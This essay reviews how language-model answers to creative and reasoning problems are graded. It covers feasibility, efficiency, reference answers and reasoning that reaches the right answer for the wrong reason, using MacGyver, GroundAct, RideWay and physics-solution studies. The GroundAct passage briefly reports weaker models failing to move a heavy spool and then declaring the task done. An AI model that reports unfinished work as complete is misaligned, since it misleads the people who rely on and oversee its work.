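Qian and colleagues also had a model classify the reasons for failure in a tenth of the wrong answers. The most common reason was an object whose shape, material or mechanics did not suit the task. This resembles the largest category of errors on MacGyver, although the models and tasks were different.

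To validate the benchmark, ten people with a background in science or engineering attempted 100 of the tasks. They chose the right object 45.0% of the time and the right object and part 14.6% of the time, which is worse than the best models. They then read the official solutions and the arguments for them, and rated the solutions an average of 3.80 out of 5 for feasibility and 3.58 for persuasiveness.

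Qian and colleagues attribute the low human scores to the dense written descriptions of objects that people would normally see and touch. That is plausible, but people would also score badly if many tasks had several good solutions. Ratings of 3.58 and 3.80 suggest that the official solutions are reasonable but not clearly the best. *CreativityBench* is therefore more convincing as a test of whether a model can find one particular use than as a measure of how often its answers are feasible.

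### What happens when someone carries out the plan?

None of these three studies reports physically testing an answer, such as by mounting a candle or rolling out dough. Tan and colleagues list the lack of real-world validation among their limitations and warn that their model judge may reject unusual solutions that would work. Human graders could make the same mistake, or they could accept plans that sound sensible but would fail. We can't tell from these studies which error is more common.

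Simulation can replace some of the guesswork. In *GroundAct*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built text-based environments in which objects have properties such as weight and temperature, and agents have limits on what they can lift. A language model issues commands, and the program checks whether each one is possible and updates the environment.

In one of their examples, an agent has to clear a workbench with a mug, a 50 kg cable spool and a coffee stain on it. The spool is too heavy for one agent to lift, and an agent must pick up a cloth before it can clean the stain. Weaker models try to lift the spool alone, try again after an explicit error message, and then declare the task done. In a written plan, "move the spool off the workbench" would look like a good step.

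The twelve largest of the fifteen models completed 85% to 97% of tasks when the instruction spelled out the action, such as putting a particular cup on a particular table. They completed 29% to 53% of the hardest tasks, which combine finding tools with teamwork. Wang and colleagues present this lower range as the result when feasibility depends on facts that the instruction doesn't mention.

The severity of the problem depends on the kind of task. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026, completed 91.0% of the tasks in which it had to recognize without being told that the task needed more than one agent, and 89.9% of those in which it had to find a tool. It completed only 55.7% of those in which it had to compare properties, for instance to find the heaviest cup.

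This simulator, like the validators for formal planning problems, depends on rules someone has written down, so it is little help in judging solutions that use objects such as melted wax and thumbtacks.

The best evidence from real execution comes from a very different kind of problem, research on language models. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out one research idea each. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. Each researcher received a random idea from a topic they preferred, without knowing who had written it, and spent about 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper.

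Expert reviewers had already scored the ideas on paper in an earlier study. A new group of 58 reviewers now scored the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Criterion | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
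| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The model-written ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four criteria before anyone tried them, and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every criterion. The study shows that the model ideas lost their large initial advantage once people carried them out. It doesn't establish that the human ideas were better in the end, because the final difference was not statistically significant on any criterion when each idea was counted once.

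Reviewers' scores for individual ideas before execution were also a poor guide to the scores afterwards, with mostly weak correlations. For excitement about model-written ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so ideas rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

Impossible steps explain little of this. Of the 66 people who signed up, 23 did not finish, but only one of them stopped because the idea was too vague and infeasible. The researchers could adjust details of the experiments but not the central method, and they made about three changes per idea.

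Some of those changes did replace impractical steps. Six of the model-written ideas involved recruiting people to evaluate results, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed that change. Even without these six ideas, the scores of the model-written ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

In MacGyver's terms, people could carry out nearly all the steps, and the reviewers had mainly misjudged whether the approach would work. Many had not really tried to predict this. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and then assessed the idea on the assumption that the experiments would succeed. Once the ideas had been carried out, reviewers could see from the results, for instance, that one elaborate method was not markedly better than a basic prompt. They also noticed missing comparisons and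 heavy computing requirements, which hardly anyone had mentioned before.

The reviewers may also have judged finished papers more strictly than proposals, which would help explain why the human ideas' overall score fell too, by 0.63 points. But stricter judging can't easily explain why the model ideas' effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points while that of the human ideas barely changed. The researchers seem to have put similar care into both groups of ideas, since reviewers scored the two groups almost the same on faithfulness to the original idea and on code quality.

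It is unclear how far this applies to household problems. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, and it is probably harder to predict whether an experiment will succeed than how a household object will behave. But if models are also better than people at making household plans sound convincing, graders who only read the plans will be too generous to the models. This bias could easily explain GPT-4's narrow lead over people on the solvable MacGyver problems.

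Researchers could check graders' feasibility judgments by carrying out a hundred of the safer MacGyver solutions and counting how often the graders were right. Most MacGyver solutions would take minutes and a few ordinary objects, whereas Si and colleagues needed about 4,400 hours of skilled work to try 43 ideas.

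## How do graders decide whether a solution is efficient?

MacGyver's graders call a feasible solution efficient if it has no needless steps and a shorter solution is unlikely to exist. Efficiency is harder to judge than feasibility, because carrying out a plan would show whether it works but not whether another plan would have been easier.

A grader can find needless steps by striking out each step in turn and asking whether the rest would still work. It is much harder to check that no shorter solution exists, because the grader would have to rule out every possible shorter solution, including ones they haven't thought of.

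In the candle problem from the graders' instructions, one solution counts as inefficient even though every step is needed. The user lights the candle, sticks it to the wall with melted wax, holds it there until the wax cools, and puts the box on the desk underneath to catch drips. Tian and colleagues call this solution inefficient only because pinning the box to the wall is better, since the box then both supports the candle and catches the wax. A grader who hadn't thought of pinning up the box would have no reason to mark the wax solution down.

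### Why counting steps misleads

Under the form's instructions, graders should consider whether a solution with fewer steps is likely to exist. The paper's definition also includes less labour, but the form does not, so a conscientious grader might simply count steps.

The number of steps depends on how someone writes the answer. The box solution has two numbered steps, but the second includes putting the candle on the box, melting some wax and using it to fix the candle in place. Written in the style of the wax solution, it would also have four steps: pin up the box, light the candle, stick it to the box with melted wax, and hold it until the wax cools. The box solution isn't shorter, but it may still be better, since a candle is more secure standing on something than stuck to a wall.

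Prompts can encourage models to merge steps in this way. In their experiments with different prompts, Tian and colleagues told the models to use as few steps as possible and ideally fewer than 100 words. A model can reduce the number of steps by making each one longer, without simplifying the plan.

Steps also differ in how much work they take. Emptying a paddling pool with a mug counts as one step, but it can take an afternoon. Draining it with a hose takes three steps (filling the hose with water, putting one end in the pool and laying the other end downhill) but much less work.

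Neither definition mentions time, cost or risk. To heat leftover pizza in a hotel room, GPT-4 suggested boiling water in the kettle, wrapping the pizza in foil and heating it with the steam. A person suggested wrapping it in foil and ironing it. Tian and colleagues consider the person's solution more efficient. It has one fewer step, but the extra step in GPT-4's solution is only switching on a kettle. A better reason to prefer the iron is that steam would probably take a long time to warm a pizza through foil. A guest worried about damaging the hotel's iron might still choose the kettle.

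Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, tested how well counts predict people's judgments of efficiency. They had 24 language models act as agents that booked rides for simulated customers in Chinese. Graders read pairs of successful bookings for the same request and chose the one with fewer avoidable detours, without seeing any counts. From 320 of these votes, Han, Fang and colleagues fitted a formula for the efficiency of a successful booking:

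score = 0.88^(extra tool calls) × 0.78^(extra messages)

A tool call is a request to the booking system, such as a route search, and a message is anything the agent writes to the customer. The score falls when the agent uses more of either than people typically needed for the same task. One extra message lowers it about as much as two extra tool calls, which makes sense because the customer has to read and answer the messages.

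On new tasks, the formula matched the graders' choice 90.6% of the time when the number of extra messages differed. When only the number of tool calls differed, it matched 50% of the time, which is chance. The grader preferred the booking with fewer calls in 11 of those 22 pairs and the one with more calls in the other 11.

The grader probably wasn't choosing at random, because a second person judged 23 pairs that differed only in tool calls and agreed with the first on 78.3% of them (a kappa of 0.66). Both could read what each call was for. Checking travel times to several pickup points may help the customer, while searching for five wrong places before using the destination the customer gave is a waste, and a count of calls doesn't reflect this difference. The samples are small and one person made most of the judgments, but the results are good evidence against grading efficiency by counting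 actions.

### Insight and brute force

Graders can also look at the kind of method a solution uses. *Creativity or Brute Force?* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares seven models' solutions to 242 maths puzzles and 236 logic puzzles from Braingle, a puzzle website, with the human-written solutions on the site. It defines a brute-force solution as one that works through the possibilities until it finds an answer. Typical signs are computer code, guessing and checking, or more calculation than a person could manage. A creative solution uses an insight to reframe the problem or find a shortcut.

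In one puzzle, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. If Sue gives Sandy a certain sum, they have the same amount. If Sandy gives Sue that sum instead, Sue has twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount.

The statements about giving money imply that Sue has 7/5 of what Sandy has. OpenAI's o3 worked this out and then, without special instructions, found the answer by what it called a direct check. Han, Xia and colleagues interpret this as testing all the possible amounts, of which there are up to 142,857. When they told it to avoid brute force, it used algebra:

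1. Write Sue's amount as d × 10^(n−1) + R, where d is the first digit, n is the number of digits and R is the number formed by the remaining digits.
2. Sandy's amount is then 10R + d, because d moves to the end.
3. Putting both into the 7:5 ratio gives 65R = d × (5 × 10^(n−1) − 7).
4. The right-hand side must be divisible by 65, which is 5 × 13. The part in brackets is never divisible by 5, so d must be 5. For numbers of up to six digits, it is divisible by 13 only when n is 6.
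5. R is therefore 38,461, so Sue has $538,461 and Sandy has $384,615.

The brute-force solution is a single step, "test every possible amount", so a grader who counted steps would call it more efficient. Testing every amount would take a person weeks but a computer well under a second. Han, Xia and colleagues judge efficiency by what a person could do, which is reasonable for a puzzle but less so for a problem that someone would naturally give to a computer.

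The table gives the percentage of solutions that used brute force, for four of the models. The "discouraged" columns are for a prompt that asked for rigorous reasoning and told the model to avoid brute force.

| Model | Maths | Maths, discouraged | Logic | Logic, discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 40.8 | 38.4 | 38.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.1 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 18.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 16.5 | 14.8 |
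| o3 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 17.9 | 12.9 |

Humans used brute force in 11% to 13% of their solutions to the maths puzzles and 8% to 10% of their solutions to the logic puzzles. So o3 used brute force about as often as humans in maths, but about twice as often in logic. o3 and the human authors also mostly used it on different puzzles. With the plain prompt, o3 alone used brute force on 9.5% of the maths puzzles, the human author alone on 7.5%, and both on 3.5%.

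This comparison favors people, because the human solutions were written for publication, presumably with plenty of time to find an elegant method. Someone seeing the puzzle for the first time might well use trial and error.

Han, Xia and colleagues used o3 to classify all the solutions, including its own, so these figures are not human judgments. The classification has only two options, brute force or not, and a solution that avoids brute force might use routine algebra rather than insight.

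They did try to measure insight more directly by having o3 divide solutions to 30 of the hardest maths puzzles into steps and label each step creative or rudimentary. DeepSeek V3's solutions averaged 4.0 creative steps and o3's 2.0, but only 10 of DeepSeek V3's 26 solutions were correct, compared with 21 of o3's 29. One example suggests why the labels are hard to trust. A puzzle asks for a number that isn't a palindrome but whose cube is. A DeepSeek model stopped its search and guessed 26, which is wrong because 26³ is 17,576 (2,201 works). Yet o3 labeled this guess the solution's only creative step.

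### Taking the harshest label

MacGyver's graders disagreed more often about efficiency than about the rest of the grade, though Tian and colleagues don't give a separate agreement figure for it. They think this is partly because a grader who doesn't know the best solution may call a poorer one efficient. If so, when only one of three graders calls a solution inefficient, that grader may know a better one.

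To fix this, they used the harshest label any grader gave as the gold label. If two graders call a solution efficient and the third calls it inefficient, the gold label is "inefficient". They write that this made the labels more accurate, but they don't explain how they checked.

A simple model shows what the rule gains and what it costs. Suppose each of three graders independently notices a real inefficiency with probability 0.4 and wrongly alleges one in an efficient solution with probability 0.1. If p is the probability that one grader says "inefficient", a majority says so with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and at least one grader says so with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. This gives:

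| | Majority vote | Harshest label |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient solutions correctly labeled inefficient | 35% | 78% |
| Efficient solutions wrongly labeled inefficient | 3% | 27% |

With these numbers, the rule more than doubles the share of real inefficiencies that the gold labels record, but it mislabels more than a quarter of the efficient solutions. It makes the labels more accurate overall if most feasible solutions are inefficient, and less accurate if nearly all are efficient.

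The model's weakest assumption is that graders notice inefficiencies independently of one another. Some inefficiencies are obvious, and almost everyone misses others, especially in problems that call for an unusual use of an object. No way of combining votes can help when none of the graders has thought of the better solution. Suppose each grader notices half of the inefficiencies with probability 0.8 and never notices the other half. Each grader still catches 40% on average, but a majority vote now catches 45% and taking the harshest label catches only 50%. Switching from the majority vote to the harshest label still raises false alarms from 3% to 27%.

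### How the rule affected GPT-4's score

Tian and colleagues' best-known result is that only 18.9% of GPT-4's answers to the solvable problems were efficient (247 of 1,306). Graders found another 555 feasible but inefficient. The 18.9% doesn't come from majority votes, though a reader could easily assume it does because the published paper explains the rule only in an appendix. The first version of the paper, from November 2023, describes the rule immediately before this result.

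In the simple model, the estimated share of efficient answers depends heavily on how often graders make mistakes. Of the 802 feasible answers, 30.8% kept the label "efficient". If graders notice 40% of inefficiencies and raise false alarms 10% of the time, about 144 answers were really efficient, or 11% of all answers. A majority vote by the same graders would have labelled about 43% efficient. If graders instead notice 70% of inefficiencies and raise false alarms 20% of the time, the true figure is about 36%. We don't know the real rates, so the reported 18.9% could be too high or too low.

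It is also unclear which answers the rule covered. For the later comparison of models and people, the first version of the paper limits it to answers that all three graders considered feasible, but the description for the 1,306 answers has no such limit. Read literally, that description would let one "infeasible" vote override two "efficient" votes, and the 37.5% of answers labeled infeasible would then be inflated too.

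GPT-4 did better in the comparison, where 24.8% of its answers were efficient. If the sample had the usual share of unsolvable problems, that is about 32% of its answers to solvable ones. A narrower rule and the different forms could each explain part of the difference. On the checking form, graders have to think about an efficient solution before they read the model's answer, and they can earn 50 cents for describing how their own best solution uses tools unconventionally. On the comparison form, they see the answer immediately, so they have less reason to look for a better one. The prompts and problems also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

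### Showing graders a better solution

If graders miss inefficiencies because they don't know the best solution, researchers could show it to them. MacGyver's reference solutions aren't suitable for this because they only had to be feasible. The clumsy wax solution would have qualified as a reference for the candle problem, and a grader who saw it might take it as the standard.

In the comparison, a randomly chosen human answer was efficient for 27.6% of the problems, while the best of several human answers was efficient for 72.8%. Under the same assumption about unsolvable problems, people found a solution that graders called efficient for about 94% of the solvable ones. The public data from Tian and colleagues include additional human solutions and graded answers, so someone could choose the best known solution for most problems without collecting any more.

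Choosing the best known solution takes more human work, and the choice is a judgment of efficiency. Graders might also mark an answer down for differing from the one they saw. The arguments for the official solutions may have swayed CreativityBench's model judge in this way, and people could be swayed too. If the best known solution isn't the best, all three graders will share the mistake, and their agreement will look better than it should.

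I would still expect this to work better than the harshest-label rule, because it gives graders the missing information.

 

Some 2026 studies of agents already give graders something to compare solutions with. In *CodeTracer* (2026), each grader receives a reference solution to a programming task and reviews all 15 agents' attempts at it. In successful attempts, the grader marks steps that repeat what earlier steps already did, such as rereading a file. Redundancy is the part of efficiency that a grader can check by reading, but someone who has seen 15 attempts at the same task should also have a good idea of which ones took a longer approach than necessary.

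Han, Fang and colleagues had three people take the agent's place in each of the 58 ride-booking tasks, and used the median numbers of tool calls and messages as the baseline for counting extra ones. The three people usually differed by about two calls and two messages, though on one task they needed 16, 19 and 24 calls. An agent can beat the baseline because it reflects what a typical person needed rather than the shortest possible route, but only 10.3% of the 496 successful bookings in the comparisons had no extra calls and no extra messages.

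This standard is much easier to defend than MacGyver's because nobody has to claim that no shorter solution exists. But applying it to MacGyver would require three people to solve each of the 1,306 solvable problems, and their step counts would still depend on how they wrote their answers.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, relied on graders' experience instead. Six computer science graduate students graded agents that carried out tasks on computers and phones, after first using the same software themselves. They scored efficiency only for successful runs, on three levels:

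- **1**: close to what an expert would do, using obvious shortcuts such as a search box;
- **0.5**: the right path with some visible waste, such as opening a wrong menu first;
- **0**: mostly trial and error, repetition or long detours.

Graders can use the middle level for a run with one small detour, which MacGyver's graders would have to call either efficient or inefficient. Comparing a run with what an expert would do is also easier than comparing it with every possible solution, at least for graders who know the software well. Pairs of graders agreed 83.3% of the time on whether a run had succeeded, but Sun and colleagues don't report agreement on efficiency separately. It is therefore unclear whether the graders' experience reduced the kind of disagreement that Tian and colleagues found.

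## When is an answer right for the wrong reason?

An answer is right for the wrong reason when its conclusion is correct but its justification is false or irrelevant. The error is in the explanation, whereas feasibility and efficiency concern what the plan would do. A reader who needs only the conclusion may never notice the error, but applying the same explanation to another problem can produce a wrong answer.

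Graders therefore have to judge the conclusion and the justification separately. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, set out the four possible combinations for solutions to maths problems. This table applies them to MacGyver's unsolvable food truck problem, in which the tools include a car engine, thin foil and a rock:

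| | Sound justification | False or irrelevant justification |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct conclusion** | Right for the right reason: "You can't reheat it, because the engine is the only source of heat and isn't safe to cook on." | Right for the wrong reason: "You can't reheat it, because the foil would tear." |
| **Wrong conclusion** | A slip at the end: "The engine is the only source of heat and isn't safe to cook on, so put the food on the engine." | Wrong throughout: "Wrap the food around the rock, which will warm it." |

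A grader who checks only the conclusion will reject both answers in the bottom row and accept both in the top row.

Shukla and colleagues call a correct conclusion with an invalid justification a "silent failure", and illustrate it with simple arithmetic. Someone buys an item for $40 and sells it for $55. A model calculates 55 − 40 as 10, adds an unexplained $5 "adjustment" and reports a profit of $15. The answer is correct because the two errors cancel. If the model subtracted correctly next time but kept the adjustment, its answer would be $5 too high.

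### Blaming the wrong object

The answer that blames the foil is a slightly awkward case because its claim about the foil is true. The problem describes the foil as very thin and easy to tear, but this doesn't explain why the food has to stay cold.

A grader can check a reason like this by imagining that the object named as the obstacle has been fixed. If the foil were stronger, the user would still have no safe source of heat, so the problem would still be unsolvable. Replacing the engine with a camping stove would probably let the user warm the food, so the engine is the real obstacle. The wrong reason matters because a user who believed it might buy thicker foil and cook on the engine.

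This check can mislead when either of two obstacles is enough to prevent a solution. If the user also had only five seconds to warm the food, a camping stove wouldn't help, but the lack of safe heat would still be a good reason why the food can't be warmed. A grader should accept either obstacle as a justification.

MacGyver's checking form has a label for such answers, "correct for the wrong reason". Tian and colleagues reported these answers separately when they graded GPT-4 on the unsolvable problems.

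Graders can use the label only when they have judged the problem unsolvable, so they can't use it to mark a false explanation of a plan that works. Suppose a model tells the cook to roll the dough with the full wine bottle "because the alcohol softens the dough". The plan is feasible and efficient, but the form gives graders no way to mark the reason as false. That reason could mislead the cook into thinking that a full bottle of water wouldn't work.

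The six-category comparison form has no such label, even for unsolvable problems, so these answers are counted with the other wrong ones. GPT-4 correctly explained far fewer unsolvable problems than people did, but we can't tell from the form's scores whether it rarely identified problems as unsolvable or sometimes did so but explained why badly.

### Incomplete, repaired and unstated reasons

Graders also need to distinguish a false justification from an incomplete one. "You can't safely reheat the food with these tools" is true but gives hardly any reason. On MacGyver's checking form, the grader must choose between "right reason" and "wrong reason", and neither fits. Such answers were probably common in at least some experiments, because several prompts limited models to "a very short justification" when they couldn't find a solution.

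How much a missing step matters depends on the task. Readers can usually fill it in themselves for a household problem, but in a mathematical proof the justification is the answer, so a missing step can be as bad as an error.

Models also make errors and then correct them. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) studies step-by-step answers to questions about supplied passages. One of its examples is a logic question about fraud. The passage states that it is fraud to sell an item you know is defective while telling the buyer it is sound. Wilton sold a bicycle with defective brakes and told the buyer it was in good condition, although he knew very little about its condition. The passage concludes that Wilton committed fraud, and the task is to find the flaw in this reasoning.

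Qwen3-8B, a small model, first wrote that the case fitted the principle. Its next step took into account that Wilton hadn't known about the brakes, and the model chose the correct option. The first step is wrong, but the final argument is sound. A user who reads to the end gets a good explanation, so calling the answer right for the wrong reason would be harsh. A researcher measuring how reliably the model reads a passage would still want to record the mistake.

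It is harder to distinguish the reason a model gives from whatever produced its answer. A model might have memorized from its training data that the food problem was unsolvable, then written a convincing explanation about the engine. Pham and colleagues call a match between the stated reasoning and the model's internal process "process faithfulness". They instead measure "context faithfulness", which is whether the supplied text supports each step, and a step can have either property without the other.

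Graders can't judge process faithfulness, or whether the written reasoning is how the model reached its answer, by reading the answer. They can only tell whether the stated reason is true and supports the conclusion. That is usually enough to decide whether to believe the answer, since a sound argument is still sound if the model found the answer some other way, but it isn't enough to predict how the model will behave on the next problem. Shukla and colleagues propose changing one important step and checking whether the model's answer changes accordingly, but they treat the result only as evidence about the written reasoning.

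### What graders found in 237 physics solutions

The most detailed evidence on this error comes from physics. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) took 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for testing language models. Each question needed several steps of reasoning and had an exact answer, which makes lucky guesses less likely. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question in numbered steps, giving 237 solutions.

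Yeadon and colleagues labeled the final answer and the reasoning separately:

| | No error in the reasoning | Error in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 130 | 24 |
| **Wrong answer** | 0 | 83 |

Of the 154 correct answers, 24 (about 16%) had an error in the reasoning. No solution had sound reasoning but a wrong answer, partly because the final answer is included in the last numbered step. A wrong answer therefore usually makes that step false.

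The 16% figure needs careful reading, because most of the 24 errors did not undermine the answer. Yeadon and colleagues sorted them by their role in the solution:

- Eight were in an exploratory passage or were mistakes that the model later repaired.
- Seven were in supplementary claims that the answer didn't need.
- Seven were numerical or algebraic errors that happened not to change the result.
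- Two were substantive failures in the argument for the answer.

One of the two substantive failures was on a question about a model of a violin. It asked which group of parameters changes when the player fits a mute to the bridge, and whether the last parameter in the group goes up or down. The solution's answer was "down", on the grounds that an amplitude decreases. But the last parameter was a resonance frequency. The answer was still correct because the mute's added mass lowers that frequency too.

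In the other example, the task was to count the values of a certain kind below 14. The solution relied on the false claim that these values come in exactly equal pairs. The two values it treated as equal are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

If only these two solutions are right for the wrong reason, they make up 1.3% of the 154 correct answers. I would also count at least some of the seven with numerical or algebraic errors. In one, the model used a wrong factor in two parts of a calculation and the extra terms cancelled. This resembles the $5 adjustment in the profit example because the written derivation depends on a false step. Counting all seven raises the share to 9 of 154, or about 6%.

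So these models rarely reached a correct answer without a good argument, but their arguments fairly often contained something false. All these percentages come from small numbers, and the three solutions to each question are not independent.

### Marking the first false step

Graders labelled the reasoning by looking for the earliest numbered step that made a false claim about the problem, physics or maths, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. That step counted even if the model later repaired the error or the answer didn't depend on it. An irrelevant statement was an error only if it was false, and a plausible claim was not an error merely because the model omitted the derivation.

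A model may try a method, find that it doesn't work and abandon it without making an error. But if it makes a false claim along the way, such as by misapplying conservation of energy, that step counts as an error.

In an example from the instructions, step 2 uses a height of 2R for a falling body when the problem gives R, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final number. Step 2 still counts as the first error. Graders don't have to decide which error caused the wrong answer, a judgment Yeadon and colleagues considered less reliable.

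In *LSR-Ben*, a collection of 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also mark only the first error, but for a different reason. Once a solution contains a false result, later steps may use it correctly. Such steps are hard to grade because they follow from what came before, but their conclusions may be false.

The rule gives a harmless slip the same label as a fatal mistake. Yeadon and colleagues could separate the 2 substantive failures from the other 22 errors only because they went back and classified each error's role. Counting answers that are right for the wrong reason requires this second classification.

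Even this simplified task is difficult. In a pilot, six annotators independently graded 18 solutions. This is how often two of them agreed:

| Question | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 0.930 |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 0.859 |
| Which step has the first error? | 0.434 |
| Which step, allowing a difference of one? | 0.643 |

These are raw agreement rates, not kappas. If the pilot solutions contained errors about as often as the main set (107 of 237), agreement of 0.859 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.72, close to the 0.71 for MacGyver's grades. People can therefore agree reasonably well that a solution contains an error without agreeing on where it is. Exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement in the annotators' discussion, so Yeadon and colleagues wrote a rule for it. They also dropped two other questions from the form after the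 pilot.

For the main study, physicists labeled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated all 237 and produced their own labels. The lead author then settled disagreements with some help from other models, without seeing which side had proposed which label. GPT-5.5 had written a third of the solutions, so it was partly judging its own work.

The physicists and the models agreed on 95.6% of final answers, and for 79.3% of solutions they agreed on whether there was an error. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. That is about 43% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

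Solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning were the hardest to label. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of these 24 solutions, but for only 26 of the other 213. The count of 24 therefore depends heavily on one person's judgment, and another careful physicist might have reached a noticeably different number.

Discussion can produce much higher agreement. In *LSR-Ben*, three annotators looked for the first error in each solution. When they disagreed, they had two rounds to read one another's reasons and reply or change their minds. Afterward, all three agreed on 93.4% of the sound physics solutions and 79.9% of the flawed ones. These figures aren't comparable with the pilot's 0.434, which measures agreement before any discussion. They also leave out solutions on which no two annotators could agree, which, together with another group of exclusions, made up about 15% of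 the data.

### Why another study found a much higher rate

Solutions with bad reasoning but correct answers seem far more common in *GRACE* than in the physics study. Pham and colleagues had people label 2,044 steps in 437 solutions by ten models. Of the solutions with at least one "unfaithful" step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer.

The 49.5% figure is the share of solutions with a faulty step that still end correctly, not the share of correct answers with bad reasoning. The equivalent figure for the physics study is 22% (24 of 107), so the gap is smaller than a comparison of 49.5% with 16% suggests.

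Part of the remaining gap comes from differences in what counts as a fault. In *GRACE*, a step is unfaithful if it contradicts the supplied text or makes a claim that the text doesn't support, even if the claim is true. In one example, a model had to name the main international airport in the city where a footballer's team was based. It recalled that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, which the passages didn't mention, and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda. The annotators marked the step as unfaithful because the model was supposed to rely on the passages, although most people would accept it as a good reason in ordinary conversation.

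Pham and colleagues also built the test set from solutions that three model judges had disagreed about. This was a sensible way to make a hard test for automatic checkers, but it means the 49.5% figure doesn't describe the models' typical answers. The human labels seem fairly consistent. Pairs of annotators reached a kappa of 0.82 on whether a step was faithful, perhaps because comparing a sentence with a passage is easier than checking frontier physics.

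The type of question could matter too. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which traces how the steps in a model's reasoning depend on one another, finds that most erroneous steps are not used to derive the final answer. When correct answers do follow from errors, it attributes some of them to multiple-choice questions, where a model can make a mistake and still choose the right option. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the results within *GRACE*, where 47.3% of the solutions with an unfaithful step reached the correct answer on the logic questions, which were multiple-choice, compared with 51.6% on the questions that required a written answer.

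### Should graders see the correct answer?

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether a reference answer helps in checking difficult solutions. Eight language models each checked all 237 solutions for errors, first without the correct answer and then with it. The prompt with the answer included a warning that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

When the solution's final answer was wrong, knowing the correct answer raised the share of errors that the checkers caught by 29.9 percentage points. When the final answer was right, the share fell by 8.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 19.6-point fall to a 3.0-point rise. The interval includes zero, so knowing the correct answer may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

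This is probably because an answer that differs from the reference tells the checker there is an error somewhere, even before they read the reasoning. They get no such warning when the answers match, and may read less carefully.

This also makes the usual scores misleading. A program that checked only the final answer would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions (78%) and pass all 130 sound ones (100%), averaging about 89% across the two groups. That is higher than the eight checkers' average of 80% with the reference answer and the best checker's 84% without it, yet the program would miss every solution that reached a correct answer through flawed reasoning.

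Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the checkers false reference answers. When they presented a flawed solution's wrong answer as the correct one, the checkers flagged errors 66 percentage points less often than with the true answer and 39 points less often than with no answer. Many checkers given the false answer approved a solution whose first error they had pinpointed without a reference answer.

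The opposite change, giving the checkers a false reference that contradicted a sound solution, was just as damaging. They flagged errors 58 points more often, and in 83% of the new cases they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than the conclusion. They apparently assumed from the reference that the answer was wrong, then found a mistake to explain it.

Reference answers can be wrong even when researchers haven't altered them on purpose. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 questions and judged the official answers to 16 of them incorrect or physically unsound. They corrected the answers to the questions they kept, but a grader who trusts the original answer key could be misled on questions like these.

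None of these experiments tested people, and it is still unknown how strongly a reference answer anchors human graders. They are probably affected too, since a correct answer gives a tired or hurried person an excuse to stop looking. But physicists may be more willing than a model to distrust an answer key, and an expert can use a correct answer to work backwards to the mistake.

The concern also applies to the human labels in these studies. Yeadon and colleagues had the reference answers available while labeling, and they acknowledge that this could have made subtle errors behind correct answers easier to miss. If so, their count of 24 is too low. The annotation screen for *GRACE* likewise highlighted the correct answer next to the question.

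In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues discarded a solution if its final answer was wrong but the annotators had found no error. This removed many cases where the annotators had missed a mistake. They had no similar check for solutions with correct answers, so a missed mistake in one of those would stay in the data as sound reasoning.

Shukla and colleagues propose that two annotators read a model's reasoning with the final answer hidden and look for the earliest invalid step. The annotators would then see the answer and judge whether the reasoning supports it, and a third annotator would settle disagreements. The plan covers 2,400 maths solutions but has no results yet.

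Shukla and colleagues assume that about 10% of their 2,400 solutions will have a correct answer and invalid reasoning, which would give them 240 cases. That matches the 24 of 237 in the physics study, but only if every harmless slip counts as invalid reasoning. At the rates implied by the stricter counts of 2 and 9, they would find roughly 20 to 90 cases. Their planned study uses smaller models and easier problems, so its rate could be quite different. They plan to add more suspicious solutions if cases turn out to be rare.

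Masking has limits because the last line of a calculation often gives the answer away, and because a grader can solve the problem independently and then look for a match. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), which studies how models evaluate maths homework, distinguishes evaluators that solve the problem themselves from those that trace the student's steps. People classified 100 evaluations by hand and found that the model had solved the problem itself in 38. A human grader who works this way could be anchored by their own answer instead of the official one.

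Masking is even less useful for MacGyver, because a justification like "The engine is the only source of heat and isn't safe to cook on" already shows that the model classified the problem as unsolvable. A better safeguard is to have graders write down their own reason before they read the model's. The checking form comes close to this by offering a bonus for explaining why a problem is unsolvable, but the explanation is optional.

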